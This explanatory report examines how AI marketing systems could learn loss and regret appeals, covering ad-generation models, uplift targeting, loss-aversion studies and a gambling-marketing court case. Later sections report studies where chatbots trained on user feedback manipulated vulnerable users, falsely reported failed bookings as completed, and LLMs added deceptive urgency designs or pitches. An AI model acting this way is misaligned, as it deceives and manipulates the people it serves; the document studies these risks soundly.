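| Full system, with some penalties aimed at specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but it also made the ads more repetitive and cut their score for correctness, relevance and compliance by a quarter. The full system corrected both problems but lowered the predicted conversion rate by more than half. A company that cared only about conversions would have had a strong reason to stop at the earlier version.

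However, these figures are predictions rather than sales. Some of the 0.450% could come from reward hacking of the kind AdLlama's developers saw, in which case the second-row ads would have sold less than predicted.

The paper prints three of RELATE's ads, translated from Chinese, but they are hand-picked and can't show a trend. One, about short-sighted children, urges parents to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". This invites parents to imagine regretting a delay, although the warning may be accurate, since short sight often worsens in childhood. The older ad for the same search also applied pressure, telling mothers to take the problem seriously. RELATE's other two ads, on weight loss and hair loss, are calm.

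### Setting the price along with the text

Software that writes the ad can also set the price. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in simulated markets. In each round, a small language model writes an ad and a second model estimates the chance of a sale at every price. The seller usually charges the price with the highest expected revenue, but sometimes tries a random one to learn more. The simulated buyer accepts or refuses, and both models learn from the answers.

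In one of these markets, the probability of a sale is

1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 4p + 0.8h))

where p is the price on a scale from 0 to 1, and h is 1 if the ad contains the word "durable" and 0 if it doesn't. If the top of the scale is €100, a seller without the word earns most by charging about €39, and 36% of buyers accept. With the word, the best price is about €48, and 47% accept. A persuasive word can therefore cost buyers money even if they would have bought the product anyway.

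The language model received only a score based on revenue. After 16,000 simulated offers, the share of its ads containing "durable" had risen from 82% to 97%, and revenue was 5.7% higher than with the untrained model. In another market, where buyers responded to ads that stated the price, the share of such ads rose from 35% to 98%, which accounted for the entire 56% rise in revenue.

Barro and colleagues built these simulated buyers to respond to one feature, so the results show that the method can find such a pattern but don't show that real buyers have one. A more realistic simulation, based on listings from the marketplace Avito, gave a gain of 5.8%. If buyers paid more after reading "last chance", the method would spread that phrase as readily as "durable".

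Barro and colleagues cite evidence from real customers in the South African loan experiment, in which showing one example loan instead of four had the same effect on demand as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. Software could also optimise timing. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of how interest fades and irritation builds up to calculate when to show ads.

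### How much Meta and Google automate

In the AdLlama test, advertisers wrote the original text and approved each variation. By late 2026, Advantage+, Meta's set of automated campaign tools, could do much more of the work. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser provides an objective, a budget, a country and materials such as pictures and text. Meta's system then decides who sees which version, where it appears and at what price.

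In June 2026, Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite of AI advertising tools for which advertisers need to supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The new features included tools for writing text and testing ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In October, MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) described a studio that produces versions of one video with different captions, lengths and endings. These reports describe what the tools can do but do not establish how many advertisers use them for the whole process.

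For a responsive search ad on Google, an advertiser can enter up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google's software chooses which to show together. In 2025 Google introduced AI Max, an option that can also write headlines from the advertiser's website.

Choosing three headlines from 15 and two descriptions from four can produce more than 30,000 different ads, counting their order. No advertiser is likely to read them all. Google can't test each one separately, since at 121,000 views per ad that would take more than 3 billion. The software has to estimate how a combination will perform from the results of similar ones.

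### Advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had used them and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't show them to Plus, Pro or business subscribers, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

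ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads based on the subject and purpose of the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about relevant topics. If the user has personalisation on, it also uses some of their other ChatGPT activity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps. Software first searches for ads that might match the conversation, then a language model interprets the chat and identifies candidate ads. Filters check relevance, expected engagement and compliance with OpenAI's rules. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

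OpenAI says it sells ads through a relevance-weighted second-price auction. It hasn't published the formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, for a weighted bid of 2.0, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a weighted bid of 2.4. The second shop wins and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 / 0.8), just enough to match its rival's weighted bid. If the relevance score includes expected clicks, ads whose wording attracts more clicks win more auctions and cost less per click.

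ChatGPT's ad system also now lets advertisers pursue results closer to a sale. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced bidding for clicks, and advertisers can now ask the system to aim for conversions.

According to these accounts, advertisers supply the headline and description, and a model separate from the one that answers users writes a neutral introduction, so the chatbot doesn't do the selling. This separation also means that the ad can't be used to argue with a user who has decided to wait. In the companion apps, by contrast, the pressure came from the chatbot itself.

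Nearly all the evidence on how users react comes from OpenAI. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Neither result shows whether someone later regretted a purchase.

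## Matching the appeal to the individual

AdLlama learned from click rates averaged over whole audiences. A wording that appeals to half the readers and annoys the rest looks mediocre in such data, even if a shop could profit by sending it only to the half who like it. Personalised marketing tries to find those people. It can work only if people differ in which message suits them best and the seller can observe something that reveals the difference.

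### What a message adds

Such a system needs to estimate uplift, the change in a person's chance of acting that a particular message causes. For message k and a person with characteristics x, it is

uplift_k(x) = E[Y | k, x] − E[Y | no message, x]

Y is 1 if the person buys and 0 if she doesn't, and E is the expected value. Uplift is therefore the purchase rate among people like her who get the message, minus the rate among people like her who get nothing.

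A customer who is likely to buy can still have a low uplift. A runner who orders new shoes every spring will probably buy, but an email adds little if she would have ordered anyway. Using field experiments on customer retention, Eva Ascarza showed in 2018 that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones an offer could persuade to stay.

Suppose a shop's customers fall into two equal groups with these purchase rates:

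| | Group A | Group B | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email | 2% | 3.5% | 2.75% |
| Neutral email | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Loss-framed email | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Better email for each group | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The loss-framed email has an uplift of 4 percentage points in group A, twice that of the neutral email. In group B its uplift is −0.5 points, because it puts off some people who would have bought without any email. If the shop has to send everyone the same email, the loss-framed one works best and the shop sells to 4.5% of customers. If the shop can tell the groups apart, it sells to 5%, which is 500 more sales per 100,000 customers.

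Matching increases sales here because the two groups respond best to different emails. If 4.5% of group B bought after the loss-framed email, that email would be the better one for both groups, and knowing who belonged to which would not increase sales, even though group A would still be far more sensitive to the loss framing. Evidence that some people react more strongly to losses is therefore not enough to show that personalising the wording is worthwhile.

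### Learning uplift from randomised messages

The shop can't observe one shopper's uplift, because she either gets the email or doesn't, so it has to estimate it from similar customers. It first sends each customer one of the two emails or nothing, at random, and records who buys. It then trains three models, one on each group, to predict purchases from characteristics such as past orders and returns. For a new customer, it gets a prediction from all three models and subtracts the no-email prediction from each of the other two. It sends the email with the larger estimated uplift, or none if both estimates are negative.

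The subtraction is meaningful only because the shop chose at random who received the discount warning. If it had always sent the warning to people with full baskets, the model's estimate of the warning's effect would include sales that the full baskets explain.

The shop can also use randomised data to estimate how well the finished rule would work. If it keeps some customers out of the training data, about a third of them will have received, by chance, what the rule would have chosen for them. Their purchase rate is an estimate of the rate the shop would get if it used the rule on everyone.

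The shop needs a lot of customers to test this. By the A/B test formula, it needs about 5,300 people per email to tell 3% from 4% in group B, and about 28,000 people for each approach to show that matching (5%) beats sending everyone the loss-framed email (4.5%). The shop also doesn't know in advance where to divide the groups, and trying hundreds of possible dividing lines carries the same risk of lucky results as testing many versions of an ad.

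Advertising also has delayed effects, and people tire of repetition. Cheng, Zhao and Xu (2025) model both in *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards*. In simplified notation, a customer with characteristics x buys x·θ₀ items on average without any ad and x·θ₁ when she sees her first ad, so that ad's uplift is x·(θ₁ − θ₀). The effect of each later ad depends on how long ago she saw the previous one, and an ad's effect can peak some time after she sees it. The algorithm estimates these effects and uses them to decide how much to bid for each chance to show her an ad.

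The algorithm learns when to show an ad, not how to word it, and its reward is the value of purchases minus the cost of the ads. Cheng and colleagues prove that its total shortfall against the best possible bidding grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers, so with four times as many customers, the shortfall per customer roughly halves. They tested the algorithm in simulations, not on people.

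### How differently people treat losses

People may respond best to different wordings partly because they differ in loss aversion. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) measured loss aversion in 3,000 people, using samples representative of the American population. They offered one sample a coin flip that paid $10 for heads and cost $12 for tails, which loses a dollar on average. 60% accepted, compared with only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Eighty-seven experts had predicted the students' answers almost exactly but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

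People are loss tolerant if they weigh losses less than equal gains, which means their coefficient of loss aversion, L, is below 1. The researchers estimated each person's L using software that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. In three measurements, 57%, 47% and 55% of the public were loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. L varied widely from person to person. In the most detailed measurement, a third of people had an L below 0.57 and another third had an L above 1.23.

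A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this loss tolerance, because most people were cautious when the bet involved no losses. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. A model that assumed people were careless with money because it came from the researchers fitted their choices very poorly. Chapman and colleagues think earlier research largely missed loss tolerance most simply because so much of it used students.

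In one experiment, interviewers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland asked 360 customers of a German car maker for the lowest price at which they would sell a toy car and the highest price they would pay for one. Of those who gave usable answers, 82% wanted more to sell it than they would pay to buy it. The selling price was typically 1.7 times the buying price, and between 1.2 and 2.6 times for the middle half of customers. The interviewers also offered six coin flips, and 71% of customers turned down at least one that was fair or favourable. Customers who were loss averse on one measure tended to be loss averse on the other.

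New-car buyers are not representative of the public, and the bets may also have failed to detect some loss tolerance. Only one of the six bets had unfavourable odds, and Chapman and colleagues criticise lists of this kind because a person can show loss tolerance only by accepting the worst bet. The two studies give different estimates of how many people are loss averse, but both found large differences between individuals.

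### Guessing a customer's attitude

A shop can't test its customers' loss aversion with bets before it emails them, so it has to guess from what it already knows. The available clues are weak. Chapman and colleagues found that cognitive ability was the best predictor among the characteristics they examined, but its correlation with loss aversion was only 0.20. The correlations were 0.16 for education and 0.10 for income.

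Gambling is closer to the behaviour that a company can see in its records. Loss-tolerant people gambled more, but the correlation between loss aversion (L) and gambling was only about −0.12. If both followed a bell curve, a company that used gambling to guess whether someone was in the more loss-averse half of the population would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

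The link between education and loss aversion varies across studies. More educated people were more loss averse in Chapman and colleagues' sample, but less loss averse among the car buyers and in Kellen Mrkva and colleagues' survey of 17,360 Americans. A shop that targeted customers by education based on one study could aim loss-framed messages at those who are less loss averse.

Attitudes to loss also seem to shift over time. When Chapman and colleagues tested the same people six months apart, the two estimates of L correlated at 0.38, and 71% of the loss tolerant and 67% of the loss averse stayed in the same category. This version of the test had only ten questions, so some of the change must be measurement error, and the underlying attitudes may be steadier than the scores.

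In the shop example, suppose group A is loss averse, group B is loss tolerant, and the shop guesses a customer's group correctly with probability q. Its sales rate is then 3.5% + 1.5% × q, which exceeds the 4.5% from sending everyone the loss-framed email only if the shop is right more than two thirds of the time. Guessing from gambling would give a rate of about 4.3%, so the shop would do better to stop personalising. Even with each customer's score from a test six months earlier, the shop would be right 69% of the time and do only slightly better than if it sent everyone the loss-framed email.

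The example probably understates what a seller with good records can do, because the seller can look at how customers responded to earlier loss-framed emails instead of measuring their loss aversion. But one customer's history contains little information, because at a purchase rate of 6%, ten emails produce fewer than one sale on average. The seller still has to combine each customer's record with those of similar people.

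People's own choices may predict their response to loss framing better than their education does. In Ferraro and Tracy's experiment on pay, loss framing had a detectable effect only among the one in five workers who preferred the loss contract. A shop could similarly look for customers who turn on alerts for expiring offers, although some of them simply like bargains.

### Advertisements matched to personality

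The best-known commercial test of psychological matching used personality rather than loss aversion. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't offer targeting by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages that earlier data linked to a trait. In the largest campaign, a beauty retailer showed women an ad written for extraverts or one written for introverts. Women were about 1.5 times as likely to buy when the ad matched their presumed personality as when it didn't.

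The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched ads reached equal numbers of people, matching added about five purchases per 100,000 people. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching raised installations by about 30%.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns had not assigned people to ads at random. Facebook's delivery software, which favors people likely to respond, selected who within each audience saw which ad. Such software can produce different results for two ads that work equally well.

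Suppose that 8% of impulsive shoppers and 2% of cautious ones buy, whichever of two ads they see. Based on early clicks, the software shows the first ad to an audience that is 60% impulsive and the second to one that is 40% impulsive. Then 5.6% of the first ad's viewers buy (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 2%), compared with 4.4% of the second's. The first ad looks 27% more effective only because a larger share of its viewers are impulsive.

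Matz and colleagues replied that the delivery software was very unlikely to explain their results. The extraverted ad did better with extraverts and the introverted ad with introverts, so the software would have had to favour a different ad in each audience. That is a fair argument against a bias towards one ad overall, but software that looks for the best viewers for each ad could produce the same pattern. We therefore can't tell from the campaigns how much of the gain came from the wording.

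Splitting the audience at random before the campaign doesn't fully solve the problem if the platform still picks who sees the ads within each half. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call this divergent delivery. A cleaner test compares the two entire halves, including people who never saw an ad, or turns off the platform's optimisation.

### Tailoring by language models

Matz and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, using ChatGPT to write messages for particular personalities, political views or moral values. They tested the messages, which included ads for consumer products, on a total of 1,788 people. Participants generally found messages that matched their own profile more persuasive. The experiments avoid the delivery problem because participants had agreed to read the messages, but they provide weaker evidence about buying because they mostly measured ratings.

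In a 2025 study, Elyas Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people compare ads that language models and human experts had written for people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants liked the models' ads and the experts' ads about equally. The models did better in a second experiment with 800 people, where they wrote for a general audience, using appeals such as scarcity. Participants preferred these ads to human-written ones 59% of the time.

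The larger experiments concern politics, where the gains from tailoring have often been small. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 use participants' personal details to write political messages for them. Among 8,587 people, the messages changed opinions, but tailored ones worked no better overall than untailored ones. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added less than one percentage point to its effect, much less than training it to be persuasive did.

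In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it raised the odds of agreement by 81% compared with a human debater. The confidence interval was wide, from 26% to 161%. Because this compares a model that had personal details with a human, it doesn't isolate the effect of the details from the model's own ability.

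In most of these experiments, the language model guessed which argument would suit a person, whereas an uplift system measures which one does. Ben Tappin and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2023, when they tested political messages on different groups and chose the best one for each. This targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives they considered, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues. Dividing people by more than one characteristic brought no further gain. A company may therefore get most of the benefit of targeting from one well-chosen fact about its customers, without a detailed psychological profile.

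None of these experiments chose loss or regret wording person by person. The nearest evidence comes from a 2004 health study in which Traci Mann and colleagues gave 63 students an article about flossing that stressed either its benefits or the harms of neglecting it. After the loss-framed article, students who were mainly motivated to avoid bad outcomes reported flossing more than those motivated to pursue good ones. After the gain-framed article, the pattern was reversed. Matching is worthwhile when responses reverse like this, but the result comes from a small sample, a personality questionnaire and a habit that costs almost nothing.

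### RTM and the betting company

An English court case shows that profiling can reach a vulnerable person even when no one has proved that the company intended it to. RTM, a problem gambler whose name the courts have kept private, lost money with the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He later sued the company for unlawfully using his data and sending him targeted marketing, which he said had made him gamble and lose more.

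The company used "propensity models" to predict what its customers would do. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, one model estimated whether people who bet outside matches would also bet during them, so that marketers could find those most open to encouragement. Another flagged customers who were unusually active on a particular game, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

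The emails RTM received promised bonuses, which are gains. People who gamble tend to be somewhat more loss tolerant, so warnings about loss may not be the best way to tempt them. An auditor who searched only for loss framing could miss the marketing that harms gamblers most.

The company tracked about 500 pieces of behavioural data per customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, an article on the first judgment. It also used customers' responses to its marketing in a continuous feedback loop. Its models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer, but never as high enough risk for the company to stop marketing to him. He could not reach the spending limits that would have stopped the marketing, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. Company witnesses accepted that some of the customers who looked most attractive to marketers might also be most at risk.

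RTM's heavy betting made him valuable to the marketing team, and his modest income kept his spending below the safety limits. The limits were based on how much a customer spent and didn't account for how much he could afford, which determined the harm. This result therefore didn't require anyone to look for a problem gambler.

A propensity model of this kind can also pick people who would have bet anyway. An uplift model would leave them out and target people who bet more because of the emails. That would waste fewer bonuses, but it could be worse for customers like RTM if marketing has its largest effect on people who are struggling to stop.

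The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025 because it found that his gambling problem had undermined his consent to the company's marketing and its use of his data. The company appealed and won on all five grounds in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). Lord Justice Warby held in the Court of Appeal that the test of consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer clearly agreed and that the agreement was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what the customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented.

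The appeal judges also rejected the finding that the company had used cookies to personalise its direct marketing to RTM. According to the evidence, the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and a bookmaker can see a gambler's bets even if he blocks cookies.

The company had accepted that it could not rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The Court of Appeal noted that the trial judge had not found that the company had such grounds in RTM's case. Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but its investigation concerned cookies in early 2023, several years after the events in this case.

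The Court of Appeal decided that some issues must go back to the High Court, where RTM still has a claim that the company processed his data unfairly. He also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether consent has a subjective element and to answer two procedural questions. On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on part of his case, according to its *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026).

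The courts have yet to decide whether the marketing made RTM gamble more, because the trial judge left compensation for later. Deciding it would in effect mean estimating the uplift for one man, and nobody can observe how much he would have bet without the emails. If the company withheld marketing from some customers at random, its records could show how much the emails increased betting among people like him.

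## How an optimising system can find loss and regret appeals unprompted

Sky Betting and Gaming's models rated RTM a "high-value" customer, although nobody has shown that the company was looking for problem gamblers. Loss and regret appeals could also emerge without anyone asking for them. A shop may set its software only to increase sales, and the software may end up sending warnings about missed discounts because they sold well. Hanson and Kysar made this argument in 1999 about firms competing in a market. For the same thing to happen inside a single automated system, four conditions must hold.

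For a system to find loss and regret appeals unprompted, some of its messages have to contain them, and those messages have to bring in more clicks or purchases than the others. The system then has to send them more often or write more like them. Any regret they cause also has to go uncounted, because otherwise it would weigh against them.

How fast the appeal spreads depends on how much better it sells. Suppose a shop retrains its software every week, and each kind of message appears in the new batch in proportion to the purchases it brought in the week before. If a share p of the messages contains a regret appeal, and these bring in w times as many purchases as the others, next week's share is

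p′ = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by w, where p is the share of messages that use the appeal and w is how well it sells relative to the others. If the appeal sells 12% better, its share grows from 1% to half in about 41 rounds. If it sells 1% better, this takes about 460 rounds. By the same rule, an appeal that sells worse than the others dies out, and one that no message contains can never spread.

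### Purchases and returns

Suppose the shoe shop sends a neutral message to 2,000 people and an urgent one to another 2,000, chosen at random.

| | Neutral message | Urgent message |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100 | 112 |
| Share returned | 5% | 20% |
| Purchases kept | 95 | About 90 |

A system that counts purchases picks the urgent message. With the same software and customers, it would pick the neutral message if someone decided to subtract returns from the count. Neither choice requires any instruction about urgency.

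The urgent message brought in 12 more purchases but about 17 more returns. The extra buyers can't account for all of those returns, so some people who would have bought and kept the shoes after a neutral message didn't do so after an urgent one. If customers had returned fewer than about 15% of the purchases made after the urgent message, it would have led to both more purchases and more shoes kept.

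### Where the first regret appeal comes from

Old advertisements are the simplest source of loss and regret appeals. Copywriters have used deadlines and low-stock warnings for decades, so a system that learns from past ads, as AdLlama did, starts with many examples. It can make urgent wording more common just by selecting appeals that people designed.

A language model can also reproduce loss and regret appeals from its training text, which includes a great deal of marketing and marketing advice. It may write "only a few left" for a shop that has never used the phrase.

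Exploration, meaning trying things out to see what works, could turn up an appeal that nobody had thought of. A language model explores by writing several different texts for the same request. The appeals it tries therefore depend heavily on what it learned in training, and an unusual one may never come up.

### What language models add to shop pages

*Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) tested these habits with 20 people who had some programming knowledge. Each played a developer for a fictional sneaker company. Half asked ChatGPT to make a product page, and half asked for a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. All of them then asked it twice, in their own words, for changes that would increase sales or sign-ups. The researchers discarded sessions in which a participant requested a particular design, such as a more prominent headline, or used a word like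 "force".

Only 6 of the 20 pages contained a deceptive design in their first version, but all 20 did by the third, with an average of 5 per page and a maximum of 9. The researchers found 11 limited-time messages, 7 low-stock notices, 6 claims of high demand and 2 countdown timers. ChatGPT had no sales figures and tested nothing on customers, so a request for more sales was enough to produce these appeals. In one session it suggested messages such as "Only a few left!" and explained that they would create a fear of missing out.

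Some of the designs on the researchers' list are mild, such as putting the company's own shoe first. The shop was fictional, so any stock figure had to be made up, and a real developer might have replaced it with a true one. But ChatGPT gave only one caution about its designs, saying a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling to avoid negative reactions.

The researchers also gave the prompts from five of the sessions to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced five limited-time messages and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced one, although Gemini sometimes failed to make the changes it proposed.

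*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a computing conference in 2026, was a larger study without human participants. Four language models wrote 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as baskets, deal banners and cancellation forms. When the instructions stated no goal, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. The share rose to 68.3% when the instructions listed business aims such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned baskets. With instructions about usability it was 46.7%, but the difference from 52.5% could be due to chance.

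In 47 cases the design used loss or guilt, mostly to discourage people from cancelling a membership. One included a warning that a member who left might not get her current price back if she rejoined. The category that contains these appeals, along with urgency and social pressure, made up only 14% of the models' deceptive designs, compared with 91% of those in Mathur and colleagues' crawl of shops built by people.

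Much of that gap probably arose because Mathur and colleagues' crawler searched text, while Chen and colleagues also counted colour and layout, including bright red buttons that, according to the models' output, would create urgency. Both studies of language models used versions from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Software that learned to steer people's choices

ChatGPT's habits come from text that people wrote. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that software can also find weaknesses in human choice without examples to copy. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games to predict a player's next move. They then trained a second program against this simulated player, rewarding the program whenever the player behaved as they intended. Finally, they tested the second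 program on real people.

In one game, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. A program set in advance which choices would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards, so neither was better overall. People still chose the program's target square 70% of the time. The program had placed most of the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player never saw them. The researchers had not given the program this tactic.

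In another game, 139 people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. They made 11.7 mistakes on average when the program arranged the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game was about trust. Players could give money to a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. When the program was the partner and its objective was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its objective was equal earnings for both sides, it repaid more.

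These games were played for pennies, and the program controlled the rewards, which gave it far more power than an email has. The researchers also gave it the goal of steering people, so it discovered only the tactics. A marketing system is in much the same position, since its builders give it the goal of raising sales and leave the method open. The tactics also depended on data about people. In simulations, a program trained against a standard learning algorithm got a human-like player to choose the target only 58% of the time.

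### Training on approval from a vulnerable few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots that learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Other language models played all the users. The researchers repeatedly let a small Meta model with safety training talk to these users, then retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst feedback.

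In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. The researchers made 2% of its users gullible or overdependent, and had them approve when it encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The other users did not reward such encouragement. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in their background information, even when those clues didn't mention gullibility. Training barely changed its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

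In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. It learned to say that the booking had gone through and to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but talked more people out of their trips.

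The question about the weather invites the user to imagine regretting the trip. Williams and colleagues didn't classify replies this way, but this reply is the closest any of these experiments comes to a system finding a regret appeal by itself. Regardless of the traveller's interests, the question was useful to the chatbot because a user who gave up on the booking would never learn that the tool had failed.

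The researchers chose the simulated users' reactions so that harmful replies would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such rewards where they exist, even if only a few users provide them, but it can't show how many real users would do so.

### Sales pitches that compete for customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to advertising. Two small language models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon product descriptions, with instructions to stay true to the descriptions. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers each chose one. The researchers then retrained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

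After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products. A language model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches for claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. The researchers ran the whole experiment with two sets of simulated customers, one based on short biographies and the other on facts such as age and income.

| Simulated customers | Model | Also trained on comments | Share of choices won | Relative rise in deceptive pitches |
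|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | No | 56.3% | 5.7% |
| Biographies | Llama | Yes | 55.9% | 14.0% |
| Biographies | Qwen | No | 50.1% | 57.1% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Yes | 50.5% | 39.6% |
| Age, income and so on | Llama | No | 58.8% | 10.7% |
| Age, income and so on | Llama | Yes | 57.1% | 46.7% |
| Age, income and so on | Qwen | No | 54.0% | 8.5% |
| Age, income and so on | Qwen | Yes | 57.8% | 6.0% |

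The paper's best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines the sales figure from the first row with the deception figure from the second. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The checker's results for the untrained model alone varied by more than that from run to run. The 46.7% rise is more convincing. It took the share from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training scored higher than every run before it.

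Deception rose in all eight comparisons, but it doesn't seem to have been what won customers. Qwen's deceptive pitches rose most when it gained almost no customers, and their rise was among the smallest when it won 57.8% of choices. In the second row, the extra deceptive pitches were 0.32% of the total. Even if every one of them had won where an honest pitch would have won half the time, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless the checker missed most of the deception, the pitches won mainly for other reasons, and the false claims, such as an invented silicone material for a watch case, accompanied whatever the customers liked.

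El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on 38 real people, who compared its pitches with the untrained model's for 49 products. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and spent no money. El and Zou also did not measure whether training made urgency or loss framing more common. The experiment supports the argument by analogy, because it shows that training on customers' choices can increase a kind of content the instructions had ruled out.

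### Systems in use

Showing that a working marketing system had discovered a regret appeal would require records in which the appeal was rare or absent at first and became more common as the system learned from customers, without anyone having asked for it. None of these experiments involved a working marketing system, and the published accounts of such systems don't settle the question either. Meta's researchers didn't report which appeals AdLlama came to use more often, and the audit of companion apps couldn't establish whether their clingy farewells came from training. For systems in use, the argument therefore rests on the plausibility of its steps, each of which can be disputed.

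### Small effects

The process is most likely to fail at the step where the appeal must sell better. Across many experiments, gain and loss versions of a message were about equally persuasive, and the "ACT FAST" message in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment had no detectable effect. In such cases, a system that learns from sales has nothing to reinforce, and the appeal would spread only by chance.

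When a loss or regret appeal works, a large platform has enough traffic to detect even a small advantage. Noisy data slow the process but don't stop it. AdLlama's ads drew more clicks even though its reward model was only slightly better than guessing.

A system that adapts to individuals could also find the few people who respond strongly, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with 2% of its users. But that chatbot had clear clues about who they were, and the clues in a shop's records are usually weak.

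### People who check the copy

A shop owner who reads every message could reject the urgent ones. Krauß and colleagues' participants had a similar chance to object, but 17 of the 20 were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the design, four gave specific criticisms. Two objected to fake reviews, one to flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline, and one to needless urgency. A shop owner might be stricter, because the participants had no real customers to lose. The participants did see the design as within their control, and most said that the person who had written the prompts should be held responsible.

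Reviewers are better at catching false statements than harmful true ones. A reviewer who reads an accurate deadline message can't see that the system sends it mainly to people who later regret buying.

### Customers who come back

A shop that depends on repeat business has a reason not to leave customers feeling cheated. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to work out when this protects customers. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they have features that make them seem better than they are. The platform can use data from other users to predict which products are glossy. According to an earlier account of the work, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the causes of gloss include behavioural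 biases that make people overrate a product for a while.

Users benefit from the platform's data if a product's superficial appeal wears off quickly. If the appeal lasts, the platform can profit by steering users to bad products that have it, which leaves them worse off. A larger range of products gives the platform more opportunities to do this.

A made-up example, much simpler than the model, shows why. Suppose a good product earns the shop €10 per purchase, and a satisfied customer buys it 20 times, for a total of €200. A glossy product earns €16 per purchase, but the customer leaves for good once she sees through it. The shop earns more from the glossy product only if she buys it at least 13 times before then. If she instead blames the product and stays with the shop, four glossy products that she buys five times each would earn the shop €320.

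In Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Ali Makhdoumi, one of the economists, describes the same switch to another product once a customer has learned that the first is bad. He doubts that competition would reliably help and thinks it could make things worse, because a user who joins several platforms gives each one data to exploit. He mentions limiting personalised recommendations as one remedy.

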